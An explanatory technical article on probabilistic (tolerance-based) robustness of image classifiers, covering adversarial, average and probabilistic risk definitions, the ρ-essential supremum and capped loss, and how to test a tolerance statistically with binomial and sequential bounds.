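# Probabilistic robustness of classifiers: tolerating errors on a fraction ρ of an ε-neighborhood

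## Background: worst-case, average-case and tolerance-based robustness

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Engineers usually build one by training a model, which means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss on many labelled examples. A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Training needs a smoother loss, commonly cross-entropy, which grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label.

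Robustness describes how a classifier's label responds to small changes in the input. Researchers define "small" by fixing a perturbation set, the set of changes they will consider. It usually contains every change δ whose size in some norm is at most a radius ε. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change to an image is the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 lets each pixel independently get brighter or darker by up to 0.25.

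An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used an optimizer to search for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify each image. They found such a change for every sample and every network they tried, and it was usually too faint to notice.

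### Threes and sevens

The effect also occurs in linear classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale digits. The model multiplies each of the 784 pixels by a weight and adds the results and a constant. The sign of the total determines the label. The model got 1.6% of the clean images wrong. They then moved every pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction pushed the total towards the wrong sign, which depends only on the sign of that pixel's weight. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read the digits easily. Each pixel changes the total only slightly, but all 784 changes push it in the same direction, so if the weights have average magnitude m, the total shifts by 0.25 × m × 784.

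Random noise of the same maximum size has a much smaller effect because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. For simplicity, suppose all the weights have equal magnitude and each pixel's change is uniform between −ε and ε. The worst-case shift is then about 48 times the standard deviation of the random shift.

Szegedy and colleagues measured a similar gap on a small network with two hidden layers. Perturbations from their optimizer, with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely hits.

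### Standard, average and adversarial risk

So a classifier can look nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on how one picks the perturbation. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set out the competing measures side by side. Write h for the classifier, ℓ for the loss and E for the average over labelled inputs (x, y) from the data distribution. Standard risk is

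SR(h) = E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ]

With the 0-1 loss, this is the error rate on unperturbed inputs, or one minus the clean accuracy. It doesn't measure how the classifier behaves on the points around each input.

Average risk brings in noise. It needs a sampling distribution r, a probability distribution over the perturbation set (uniform, say), from which to draw δ:

Average risk(h) = E[ E_δ∼r[ ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ] ]

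With the 0-1 loss, this is the chance of an error when a random input meets a random perturbation.

Adversarial risk drops the sampling distribution and takes the worst perturbation in the set for each input:

AR(h) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ]

With the 0-1 loss, the worst-case risk is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed perturbation causes an error, even if such perturbations are rare.

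Average risk does not show how errors are distributed across inputs. For example, a hypothetical classifier A that errs on every perturbation of 1% of inputs and nowhere else has an average risk of 1%, as does a classifier B that errs on 1% of the perturbations around every input. Adversarial risk distinguishes the two, at 1% for A and 100% for B, but it is also 100% for a classifier that gets everything wrong.

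### Adversarial training and the complaints about it

Adding noise to the training images lowers average risk fairly easily, but it does very little against an adversary who searches for perturbations that cause errors. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on the full set of MNIST digits, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images, while two networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial perturbations misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

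That last approach, training on perturbations found by an attack, is called adversarial training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it the form that most later work uses, a min-max problem in which an inner step looks for the perturbation with the highest loss and an outer step adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss at that perturbation. The inner step uses projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the perturbation set, then repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. If a move leaves the set, PGD projects the result back to the nearest allowed point. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their best network had an adversarial accuracy (the share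 of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack) of 46% against the strongest attacks they tried.

One complaint about worst-case robustness is that it lowers clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) proves that this happens in a simple setting where the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. A large number d of weak features are almost pure noise, each with its mean shifted by a tiny amount η towards the correct label, but their average predicts the label more than 99% of the time once η reaches 3/√d. An attacker who moves every feature by 2η can make this average point to the wrong label while barely changing the strong feature. As a result, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, while a classifier that relies on the strong feature alone gets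 95% on both.

That distribution is constructed, and real data need not resemble it. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when there are few training examples, but usually lowers it on the full datasets. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean loss of 7.59 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ setting, compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The best models lose less. The top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, against 94.78% for a network with standard training, but the RobustBench model is larger and used 300 million synthetic images.

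The worst case is also hard to compute. The loss has many local peaks inside the perturbation set, and each run of PGD climbs only one of them. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. They conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist, so a failed attack does not prove that the classifier is robust. Formal verification can prove it, but Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, point out that the problem is NP-hard and that the exact verifiers of the time could not handle common image networks. Training against the worst case is also slower, since every parameter update needs new perturbations.

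Adversarial risk also gives a perturbation that would turn up once in a billion draws the same weight as one that turns up in every second draw. Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training therefore overcompensates for rare events. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) had made a similar point in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, arguing that in non-malicious settings an error on a highly unlikely input may be acceptable in practice.

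The strength of this last complaint depends on where the perturbations come from. Sensor noise does not depend on the classifier's weights, so a pocket that noise almost never hits will cause almost no errors. But an attacker who knows the weights can find the pocket directly. In the 3-versus-7 example, the signs of the weights were enough to compute the worst perturbation without any search. Zhao (2025) makes roughly the same distinction in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, associating worst-case robustness with security and probabilistic robustness with reliability and safety, where it is enough to keep the risk of an error below an acceptable level.

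### Tolerating a fraction ρ

Tolerance-based robustness is a middle ground in which a classifier is robust at an input if it errs on at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations around that input, weighted by the sampling distribution. With ρ = 0.02, classifier B above is robust at every input and classifier A fails at one in a hundred. With ρ = 0.005, B fails at every input and A still fails at one in a hundred.

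Robey and colleagues trace the idea of tolerating rare failures to chance-constrained optimization, which they date to 1958 work by Charnes and colleagues. A planner requires a constraint to hold with, say, 99% probability instead of in every conceivable scenario, which often allows a much cheaper plan. They also cite smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng published in 2004 to explain why some algorithms with terrible worst-case running times are fast in practice. It measures the expected running time after a small random change to the input, so isolated bad inputs no longer dominate the result. The connection is looser because smoothed analysis takes an average and sets no tolerance. Both fields share the premise that a few rare cases account for most of what is lost by insisting on the worst case.

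Webb and colleagues applied this thinking to neural network verification in 2018. Verifiers traditionally check only whether any counterexample exists. Webb and colleagues proposed estimating the probability that an input drawn from a chosen distribution is a counterexample, using a sampling method for rare events. Their motivating example is a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Such a network will almost certainly have some counterexamples, so confirming that one exists does not help a manufacturer decide whether to deploy it. They argued that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, and that the useful thing to show is that the probability of a counterexample is below that level.

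Mangal and colleagues introduced the name "probabilistic robustness" a few months later, for a rather different property. With ε as the radius and ρ as the tolerance (they write δ and ε), a network f has it if

Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − ρ

where x and x′ are independent draws from the data distribution and k is a constant. In words, pairs of nearby inputs must nearly always produce outputs that are close in proportion. The tolerance here covers all pairs at once. A network could fail on every perturbation of some unusual input and still pass, provided such inputs are rare enough, so the property gives no assurance about any particular input. Mangal and colleagues described an algorithm for checking it but had not yet tested it on real networks.

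Later writers disagree about who originated probabilistic robustness. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) credits Mangal and colleagues, while *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) credits Webb and colleagues. Webb and colleagues' 2018 paper is the closer precursor of the version that sets a tolerance at each input.

In 2022, Robey and colleagues added a training objective. They apply the tolerance to each input separately, count the share of inputs that exceed it, and train the classifier to make that share small. Other researchers had already interpolated between average and worst-case loss, one through a family of norms with an exponent q and another through a soft maximum with a parameter t. Robey and colleagues object that nobody can say what a given q or t implies about the robustness of the result. A value of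 ρ is easier to interpret, since 0.01 means that up to 1% of the perturbations may cause errors.

Research since then has focused more on measuring probabilistic robustness than on improving it. Zhao lists 15 papers from 2019 onwards that estimate some form of it and only three that try to improve it. A common benchmark for the training methods appeared in late 2025, when *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models.

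A claim that a real classifier is probabilistically robust has to specify the perturbation set, the sampling distribution and ρ, since the same network can pass under one choice and fail under another. Testing the claim means using a limited number of samples to estimate a probability that may be very small. Interpreting the result is harder, because passing under random sampling may or may not limit the errors that an attacker can find by searching. The sampling distribution and ρ also need a justification from the application, which convenient defaults may lack. If the classifier fails, the next step is to train a better one and compare it fairly with the alternatives, including networks trained with ordinary adversarial training, which uses no tolerance.

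## Writing down the definition

Take one labelled input (x, y) and a classifier h. The perturbation set is usually a ball around zero:

Δ = { δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Robey and colleagues use the ℓ∞ norm in their experiments, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so 8/255 lets each pixel move by up to eight steps. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, also require x + δ to be a valid input. A black pixel can't get darker, so the software has to either clip the perturbed image or draw a new perturbation. These two options produce different noise on very dark and very bright pixels.

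Robey and colleagues take the sampling distribution r to be uniform, so each pixel changes independently and every change between −ε and ε is equally likely. *It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) allow a different distribution for each input x. The size of camera noise, for example, depends on how bright the scene is.

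With Δ and r fixed, the local error probability is

q(x, y) = Pr over δ∼r of [ h(x + δ) ≠ y ]

This is a number between 0 and 1 that belongs to a single input. The threshold loss compares it with the tolerance:

threshold loss = 1 if q(x, y) > ρ, and 0 if q(x, y) ≤ ρ

Averaging over labelled inputs from the data distribution gives the probabilistic risk that Robey and colleagues set out to minimize:

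PR(h; ρ) = E[ 1 if q(x, y) > ρ, else 0 ]

This is the share of inputs at which the classifier isn't robust. The formula contains two fractions that are easy to mix up, one over perturbations and one over inputs. If ρ = 0.01 and the probabilistic risk is 0.05, then for 95% of inputs the classifier gets at least 99% of the perturbations right. Calling this classifier "99% robust" or "95% robust" would not make clear which fraction is meant.

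An input with q exactly equal to ρ counts as robust. This rarely matters when q is the true probability, but it matters a lot when q is an estimate. With 100 sampled perturbations and ρ = 0.01, an input with one error passes under "at most ρ" and fails under "less than ρ".

Mu and Lim restrict the tolerance ρ to values below 1/2, which ensures that at most one label can pass at any input, because two labels can't each be predicted for more than half of the perturbations. Setting ρ = 0 is slightly weaker than requiring worst-case robustness. Under a uniform distribution, a single bad perturbation has probability zero, so q can be 0 even though an adversarial example exists.

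### The ρ-essential supremum

The threshold loss only works with right and wrong labels. For a general loss such as cross-entropy, Robey and colleagues replace the maximum in adversarial risk with the ρ-essential supremum:

ρ-ess sup of ℓ = the smallest u such that Pr over δ∼r of [ ℓ(h(x + δ), y) > u ] ≤ ρ

In words, throw away the worst perturbations, up to a total probability of ρ, and report the largest loss among the rest. For a small example, let Δ contain just ten equally likely perturbations with these cross-entropy losses:

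0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.90, 2.40, 6.10

| ρ | Losses discarded | ρ-essential supremum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6.10 |
| 0.05 | none | 6.10 |
| 0.10 | 6.10 | 2.40 |
| 0.20 | 6.10, 2.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 6.10, 2.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 6.10, 2.40, 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 6.10, 2.40, 0.90, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.15 |

A tolerance of 0.05 has no effect here because each loss already accounts for 10% of the probability. The size of a discarded loss doesn't matter either. If the largest loss were 600 instead of 6.10, every row from ρ = 0.10 down would have the same result. (CVaR, which Robey and colleagues use for training, averages the worst losses and so does depend on their size.)

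The threshold loss is the special case in which ℓ is the 0-1 loss. With only two labels, the classifier errs when it gives the correct label a probability below 1/2, which corresponds to a cross-entropy above ln 2, or about 0.69. Three of the ten losses in the list are above that, so q = 0.3. The ρ-essential supremum drops below 0.69 at ρ = 0.3, where the threshold loss also switches from 1 to 0.

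Setting ρ = 1/2 gives the median loss, which can differ from the mean loss even when the perturbation δ has a symmetric distribution. In the example, the perturbations are equally likely, but the mean loss is 1.055 and the value at ρ = 1/2 is 0.15. Robey and colleagues write that ρ = 1/2 recovers the average loss when the sampling distribution is symmetric, as the uniform distribution is, but that requires the losses themselves to have equal median and mean. They add that the median and mean losses differ for general distributions, and that in practice they care about values of ρ close to zero.

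The same paper has two slips in its formulas. First, one version of the definition requires the probability that the loss is at or below u to be strictly greater than 1 − ρ, which is impossible at ρ = 0. The formal definition instead requires the probability of exceeding u to be at most ρ, as above, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the formal version. The second slip is equating the ρ-essential supremum with the inverse distribution function at ρ. By the paper's own definition, the function should be evaluated at 1 − ρ, because the ρ-essential supremum is an upper quantile of the loss. In finance this quantile is called value at risk.

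### The capped loss

The threshold loss jumps from 0 to 1 at ρ and is flat everywhere else. Reducing q from 0.9 to 0.2 earns nothing if ρ = 0.1. Bungert and colleagues study a continuous replacement:

capped loss = min( q(x, y) / ρ, 1 )

It is never below the threshold loss. If q > ρ, then q/ρ is greater than 1, the cap applies, and both losses equal 1. If q ≤ ρ, the threshold loss is 0 and the capped loss is q/ρ, which can't be negative. The gap is widest at q = ρ, where the threshold loss is still 0 and the capped loss has already reached 1. For ρ = 0.1:

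| q | Threshold loss | Capped loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 |

Bungert and colleagues note that this is the smallest concave function of q that lies on or above the threshold loss. A concave function has no jumps in the interior of its domain, so if it is at least 1 for every q above ρ, it is also at least 1 at ρ. Between 0 and ρ, it must then lie on or above the straight line q/ρ, which rises from 0 at q = 0 to 1 at q = ρ.

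Concavity lets Bungert and colleagues prove that a best classifier exists for the capped loss when h can be any measurable classifier with two labels. They could not prove this for the threshold loss. In their example of what goes wrong, two points with different labels are close enough for their ε-balls to overlap. If the overlap is 20% of each ball, ρ = 0.18, and the classifier gives half of the overlap to each label, then both points have q = 0.1 and the threshold loss is zero. This holds whether the classifier divides the overlap with one straight cut or into a thousand thin stripes. As the stripes get thinner, they approach an even mixture of the two labels, which isn't a classifier. A classifier with zero threshold loss does exist here, but the usual existence proof, which takes the limit of better and better classifiers, fails.

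In this example, the average capped loss is also lower when one label gets the whole overlap, whereas the threshold loss is lower when the labels share it equally. With equal sharing, each point has a capped loss of 0.1/0.18, or about 0.56. If one label gets the whole overlap, one point has a capped loss of 0 and the other has a capped loss of 1, for an average of 0.5. So although the capped loss bounds the threshold loss from above, a classifier that minimizes one need not minimize the other.

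### Averages without a tolerance

Average probabilistic robustness does not use ρ. It is the mean of 1 − q(x, y) over inputs, which equals one minus the average risk under the 0-1 loss. Mu and Lim call it tower robustness, after the tower law for averages of averages. Robey and colleagues report it in a column for augmented data. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues call it PR and calculate it only over correctly classified inputs.

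Mu and Lim prefer the average because ρ is one more number to justify and results with different tolerances are hard to compare. Those are fair objections, but the average is 99% both for classifier A, which fails on every perturbation around 1% of inputs, and for classifier B, which fails on 1% of the perturbations around every input.

The two kinds of measure do constrain each other. Every input that fails the tolerance has q > ρ, so it adds more than ρ to the sum of the local error probabilities. This gives a form of Markov's inequality, which Mu and Lim use to connect the measures:

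share of inputs with q > ρ ≤ (average of q) / ρ

The bound is often loose. In PRBench, a ResNet-18 (a common image network) trained on CIFAR-10 without any robustness method has an average of 97.64% at radius 0.03, so the average of q is 2.36%. For ρ = 0.1, the bound on the share of inputs that fail is 23.6%, and 4.96% failed. For ρ = 0.01, the bound is 236%, which is no constraint, and 10.18% failed. Conversely, if a share s of inputs passes at tolerance ρ, the average is at least s × (1 − ρ).

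### Other things that go by the same name

Mangal and colleagues require the distance between the outputs of two nearby inputs to be at most k times the distance between the inputs. This needs real-valued outputs, so for a classifier they suggest using the probabilities it assigns to the labels. The condition doesn't depend on the correct label or on whether the predicted label changes. Suppose k = 1, distance is the largest change in any coordinate, and two inputs are 0.1 apart. If the probabilities go from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the predicted label flips, but the outputs move by only 0.02, so the pair satisfies the condition. If they go from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.60, 0.40), the label stays the same, but the outputs move by 0.39, so the pair violates it. Zhao calls this property probabilistic Lipschitzness, which seems like a better name because it avoids confusion with a tolerance on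 errors.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, turn the question around. Instead of fixing an acceptable error and asking how often the network exceeds it, they fix the probability and report the error. A network is θ-robust at significance α if θ is the smallest value for which

Pr[ error on the noisy test set ≤ θ ] ≥ 1 − α

The noise is Gaussian with a chosen standard deviation, so there is no radius ε. For classifiers, the error is the Brier score, which is the test-set average of half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. A smaller θ means a more robust network. The experiments use α = 0.05.

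This has the same form as the ρ-essential supremum, with α in place of ρ, but it applies to the error of the whole test set. (In their paper, ρ names the function that returns θ.) On MNIST they use 1,000 test images, each with its own noise. The average of 1,000 noisy errors should vary very little between draws, so θ should be close to the mean error whatever α is. A few images on which nearly every perturbation causes an error would barely change θ. To make a statement about each input, one would have to compute a quantile for each, as Robey and colleagues do.

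Definitions also differ in what counts as an error. Zhao's version compares h(x + δ) with the classifier's own prediction h(x) instead of the true label y. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) also describe robustness as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged. This is convenient when there are no labels, for example on inputs that a deployed system is receiving. But it measures only stability, so a useless classifier that labels every scan "healthy" gets a perfect score because its prediction never changes.

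If the classifier labels x correctly, then h(x) = y and the two versions of the definition agree. If it mislabels x, they can give opposite answers. When the classifier gives the whole neighborhood the same wrong label, the error probability is 1 against the true label and 0 against the classifier's own prediction. When it mislabels only x, the error probability is 0 against the true label and 1 against the prediction.

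How ties are counted matters less. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues count an error whenever some wrong label's score, before the network converts scores to probabilities, equals or exceeds the correct label's. Ordinary software might break such a tie in favor of the correct label. Exact ties are rare in full-precision arithmetic, but a low-precision network can produce them.

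### When the classifier gets the center wrong

One flaw in the threshold loss is that it doesn't always count an error at x itself. The unperturbed input corresponds to δ = 0, which has probability zero under a uniform distribution, so q doesn't depend on whether the classifier gets x right. Bungert and colleagues point out that the loss is zero for a misclassified input as long as most of its neighbors have the correct label.

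Mu and Lim illustrate this with two points, one red and one blue. The classifier's red region has a thin spike that reaches into the blue point's ball and covers the blue point. The spike takes up less than a fraction ρ of the ball, so both points have zero threshold loss, even though the classifier mislabels the blue one. Repeating this for every point in a test set could produce a classifier with zero probabilistic risk and zero clean accuracy. Mu and Lim also remark that the definition does not emphasize predicting the original x correctly.

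Adversarial risk doesn't have this problem. The set Δ contains δ = 0, so the worst perturbation is always at least as bad as no perturbation. Bungert and colleagues' repair restores that property by taking the larger of the ordinary loss and the probabilistic one:

max{ ℓ(h(x), y), ρ-ess sup of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) }

With the 0-1 loss, an input now costs 1 if the classifier gets it wrong or if q > ρ. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

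repaired risk = SR(h) + share of inputs with h(x) = y and q(x, y) > ρ

SR(h) is the standard risk. The remaining term counts inputs that the classifier gets right but that have too many misclassified neighbors. These inputs lie near the decision boundary, the border between regions with different labels. Bungert and colleagues show that the term behaves like a measure of the boundary's length.

Changing the sampling distribution has nearly the same effect. If the distribution puts slightly more than ρ of the probability on δ = 0, a wrong label at x is enough to exceed the tolerance. This barely affects correctly classified inputs, since for ρ = 0.01 their effective tolerance rises only to about 0.0101.

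An error at the exact point x matters in practice, even if real inputs always arrive with fresh noise and x never occurs again. Test images are samples of what the system will see, and they already contain camera noise, so an error on one of them is an ordinary error. A measure that doesn't count it will mislead people who read the measure as a stronger form of accuracy.

The flaw also arises only when the boundary bends around a misclassified point, so that most of the point's neighbors are still classified correctly. If a linear classifier with two labels misclassifies x, and the sampling distribution is symmetric, at least half of x's neighborhood lies on the same wrong side of the flat boundary, so x fails whenever ρ is below 1/2.

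Bungert and colleagues checked whether real networks do this. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with Robey and colleagues' method, collected every training and test image that it misclassified, and drew 100 perturbations of each. For the vast majority of these images, the network misclassified all 100 perturbations too. For some, however, it classified a large proportion of the perturbations correctly, in some cases nearly all of them. Such images still appeared when they repeated the experiment with a network trained on the repaired loss, and they found no strong evidence that the repair made these images rarer.

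They blame approximation, because training on either loss requires an average over a high-dimensional set of perturbations, which they estimated from 20 samples per image. This is plausible, but their theoretical guarantee is also rather weak. It covers the limit in which ρ goes to zero, where if the best classifier gets x wrong, it must also get some part of the neighborhood wrong with positive probability. That part can be tiny, so even a perfectly trained network could misclassify an image and still get 95 of 100 perturbations right without contradicting the theorem. The repair counts such an image as an error, which is useful for evaluation, but it doesn't stop a network from making that error.

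### ProbAcc and its two denominators

ProbAcc(ρ) is the version of the measure that people report for a test set. Robey and colleagues define it as the share of inputs for which the probability of a correct label is at least 1 − ρ, or equivalently q ≤ ρ. It is one minus the average threshold loss, so it inherits the problem with misclassified centers. (Bungert and colleagues print the condition as a probability of a correct label greater than ρ. This must be a typo, since it would make the test easier as ρ shrinks, and their reported accuracies go down.)

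In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues leave out the inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any perturbation. The following example has four inputs and ρ = 0.05:

| Input | Unperturbed label | q | q ≤ ρ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.00 | yes |
| 2 | correct | 0.03 | yes |
| 3 | correct | 0.20 | no |
| 4 | wrong | 0.97 | no |

Over all four inputs, ProbAcc(0.05) is 2/4, or 50%. Without input 4, the same classifier scores 2/3, or 67%. Now suppose that input 4 still has the wrong label but q = 0.02, like Bungert and colleagues' blue point. ProbAcc over all inputs rises to 3/4, or 75%, while the PRBench version, which leaves out input 4, stays at 67%. Under the repaired loss, which also requires the center to be correct, the score is 50% for either value of q.

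Zhang and colleagues present their choice as a correction, saying that Robey and colleagues' code includes misclassified inputs and that keeping a wrong prediction under noise isn't meaningful robustness. This argument is right about definitions that compare h(x + δ) with h(x), but it doesn't really apply to ProbAcc, which compares h(x + δ) with the true label. An input that is "robustly wrong" has q close to 1, so ProbAcc already counts it as a failure. ProbAcc wrongly counts a misclassified input as robust only when the classifier is correct on most of its neighbors, and such inputs seem to be rare.

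They also quote Li and colleagues (2024), who say that a wrongly classified sample should have a robustness of 0. This supports keeping such inputs in the denominator and scoring them as failures, as the repaired loss does. Leaving them out gives a high score to a classifier that gets few inputs right but is stable on those few. Since PRBench calculates adversarial accuracy over the whole test set, its adversarial and probabilistic columns have different denominators.

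Fortunately, the PRBench figure is easy to convert:

share of all inputs with a correct center and q ≤ ρ = clean accuracy × ProbAcc over correctly classified inputs

In the example, the product is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. For the standard ResNet-18 above, with a clean accuracy of 94.85% and a ProbAcc(0.01) of 89.82%, it is 85.2%. The product seems like the best single number to report, since neither kind of misclassified input can raise it. The choice of number can change which training method ranks first.

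### What a complete claim must state

- The perturbation set, including the norm, the radius, the scale of the inputs and what happens at the edges of the valid range. "ε = 8" and "ε = 8/255" can be the same radius on different brightness scales.
- The sampling distribution over that set, and whether it depends on the input.
- What counts as an error: a label that differs from the true one, or from the classifier's own prediction on the unperturbed input. If ties are possible, how they count.
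- The tolerance ρ, with "at most" or "less than". For an average, that there is no tolerance.
- The loss, if it isn't the 0-1 loss, and whether the reported value is a ρ-essential supremum, a capped loss or something else.
- How inputs with a wrong unperturbed label enter the score: by their q alone, as automatic failures, or not at all. In the last case, the clean accuracy as well, so that readers can convert.
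- The test set, the number of perturbations sampled per input, and the confidence level of any guarantee.

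## Testing whether a classifier meets the tolerance

Computing the local error probability q exactly is impractical for a large network, so a tester estimates it from random perturbations. The tester draws n independent perturbations δ from the sampling distribution, runs the classifier on x + δ for each one, and counts the wrong labels. If k labels are wrong, k/n is an unbiased estimate of q. This estimate can fall below ρ by chance even when q does not, so the tester needs an upper bound on q to show that it is below ρ. Any such bound holds only for the distribution sampled, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* reports lower robustness for the same networks under less favorable noise.

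### From an error count to a bound

Each draw is an error with probability q, independently of the others, so k has a binomial distribution. The exact upper bound at confidence 1 − α is the value u that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · u^i · (1 − u)^(n − i) = α

The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors when the true error probability is u. The input passes if u ≤ ρ. With this rule, an input with q > ρ passes with probability at most α.

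Mu and Lim recommend this exact test over the Agresti–Coull interval, a normal approximation. In their example, 30 draws produce 2 errors and ρ = 0.01. They take the approximation's lower bound, 0.0153, as evidence that q is at most 0.01. This is backwards, because a lower bound above ρ suggests that the input fails. The relevant number is the upper bound, which is about 0.19 with the approximation and 0.195 with the exact method, so the input does not pass by either. The exact test is still the better default because its rate of false passes never exceeds α, however small n or q is.

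With no errors at all, the sum shrinks to a single term, (1 − u)^n = α. The input passes if (1 − ρ)^n ≤ α. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − ρ) is negative, gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − ρ)

| ρ | Error-free draws for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10^-4 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10^-6 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

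At 95% confidence, the number of draws needed, n, is close to 3/ρ. For ρ = 10⁻⁶, that means three million draws per image, which may be feasible for one image, but 10,000 test images would need 30 billion. This makes testing difficult if ρ has to be tiny to constrain an attacker.

The zero-failure rule uses the fewest draws, but it rejects many inputs that meet the tolerance. An input with q = 0.001 has a tenth of the error rate that ρ = 0.01 allows, yet it produces at least one error in 299 draws about 26% of the time. Allowing one error raises the requirement to 473 draws, two errors to 628, and three to 773. With 773 draws and up to three errors allowed, the same input passes about 99% of the time.

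The number of draws needed goes to infinity as q approaches ρ, so any fixed number will leave some inputs undecided. By Mu and Lim's sample-size formula, keeping both kinds of mistake at 5% with ρ = 0.01 takes roughly 570 draws if q = 0.001, 3,100 if q = 0.005, and 102,000 if q = 0.009.

### What 100 samples can show

According to Mu and Lim, Robey and colleagues draw 100 perturbations per image and compare the fraction of errors directly with ρ. At ρ = 0.01, an image passes with zero errors or one, which happens with probability

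(1 − q)^100 + 100 · q · (1 − q)^99

| True q | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.5% |
| 0.005 | 91.0% |
| 0.01 | 73.6% |
| 0.02 | 40.3% |
| 0.03 | 19.5% |
| 0.05 | 3.7% |

Suppose ρ = 0.01 and an image passes if it has at most one error in 100 draws. An image with twice the allowed error probability then passes about 40% of the time, and an image exactly at the tolerance fails about a quarter of the time. One error in 100 draws gives a 95% upper bound of 4.7% on the error probability. Even zero errors gives a bound of 3.0%, so 100 draws can never show at that confidence that the error probability is at most 0.01.

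These mistakes also bias ProbAcc, and adding more images doesn't remove the bias. Its direction depends on how many images lie just above ρ and how many just below. If the values of q are spread evenly from zero to well above ρ, the share of images that passes is the same as if the tolerance were 2/101, or about 0.02. A figure labelled ProbAcc(0.01) is then closer to ProbAcc(0.02). If most borderline images are just below ρ, the measured value is too low.

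For real networks, the effect is probably modest. In the PRBench results for the standard ResNet-18, about 5.2% of correctly classified images had q between 0.01 and 0.1. If those values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the pattern continues below 0.01, a test with 100 draws would overstate ProbAcc(0.01) by roughly one percentage point. That error matters when comparing two training methods whose scores differ by a point, unless both have the same bias.

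Requiring u ≤ ρ usually reverses the bias, because borderline images that meet the tolerance now tend to fail the test. This makes the count conservative, though less so with more draws per image.

If all 10,000 images in a test set had q just above ρ, about 500 would still pass at α = 0.05, so testing each image at that level does not give 95% confidence that every image that passed meets the tolerance. The simplest way to get that confidence is to divide α by the number of images. With α = 0.000005 per image, the zero-failure rule requires 1,215 draws per image instead of 299, about four times as many.

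### Stopping early

Many images are easy to decide. If the classifier gets an image wrong on half the perturbations, for example, a tester does not need 299 draws to reject it. But the binomial bound is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so the tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Suppose a tester applies the zero-failure rule at 299 draws, continues to 473 if there was an error, then to 628 if the second bound also fails, and accepts the image at the first bound that passes. An image with q just above 0.01 then passes about 9.3% of the time instead of 5%.

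A sequential test lets the tester check the result after every draw. Wald's 1945 test compares two candidate values of q, such as 0.005 and 0.01, by keeping a running log-likelihood ratio. Each error adds ln(0.01/0.005), or 0.69, and each correct label subtracts 0.005. If both of the test's error rates are set at 5%, the image fails when the total reaches 2.94 and passes when it reaches −2.94. An image with q = 0.5 fails after about 10 draws, and one with no errors passes after 585.

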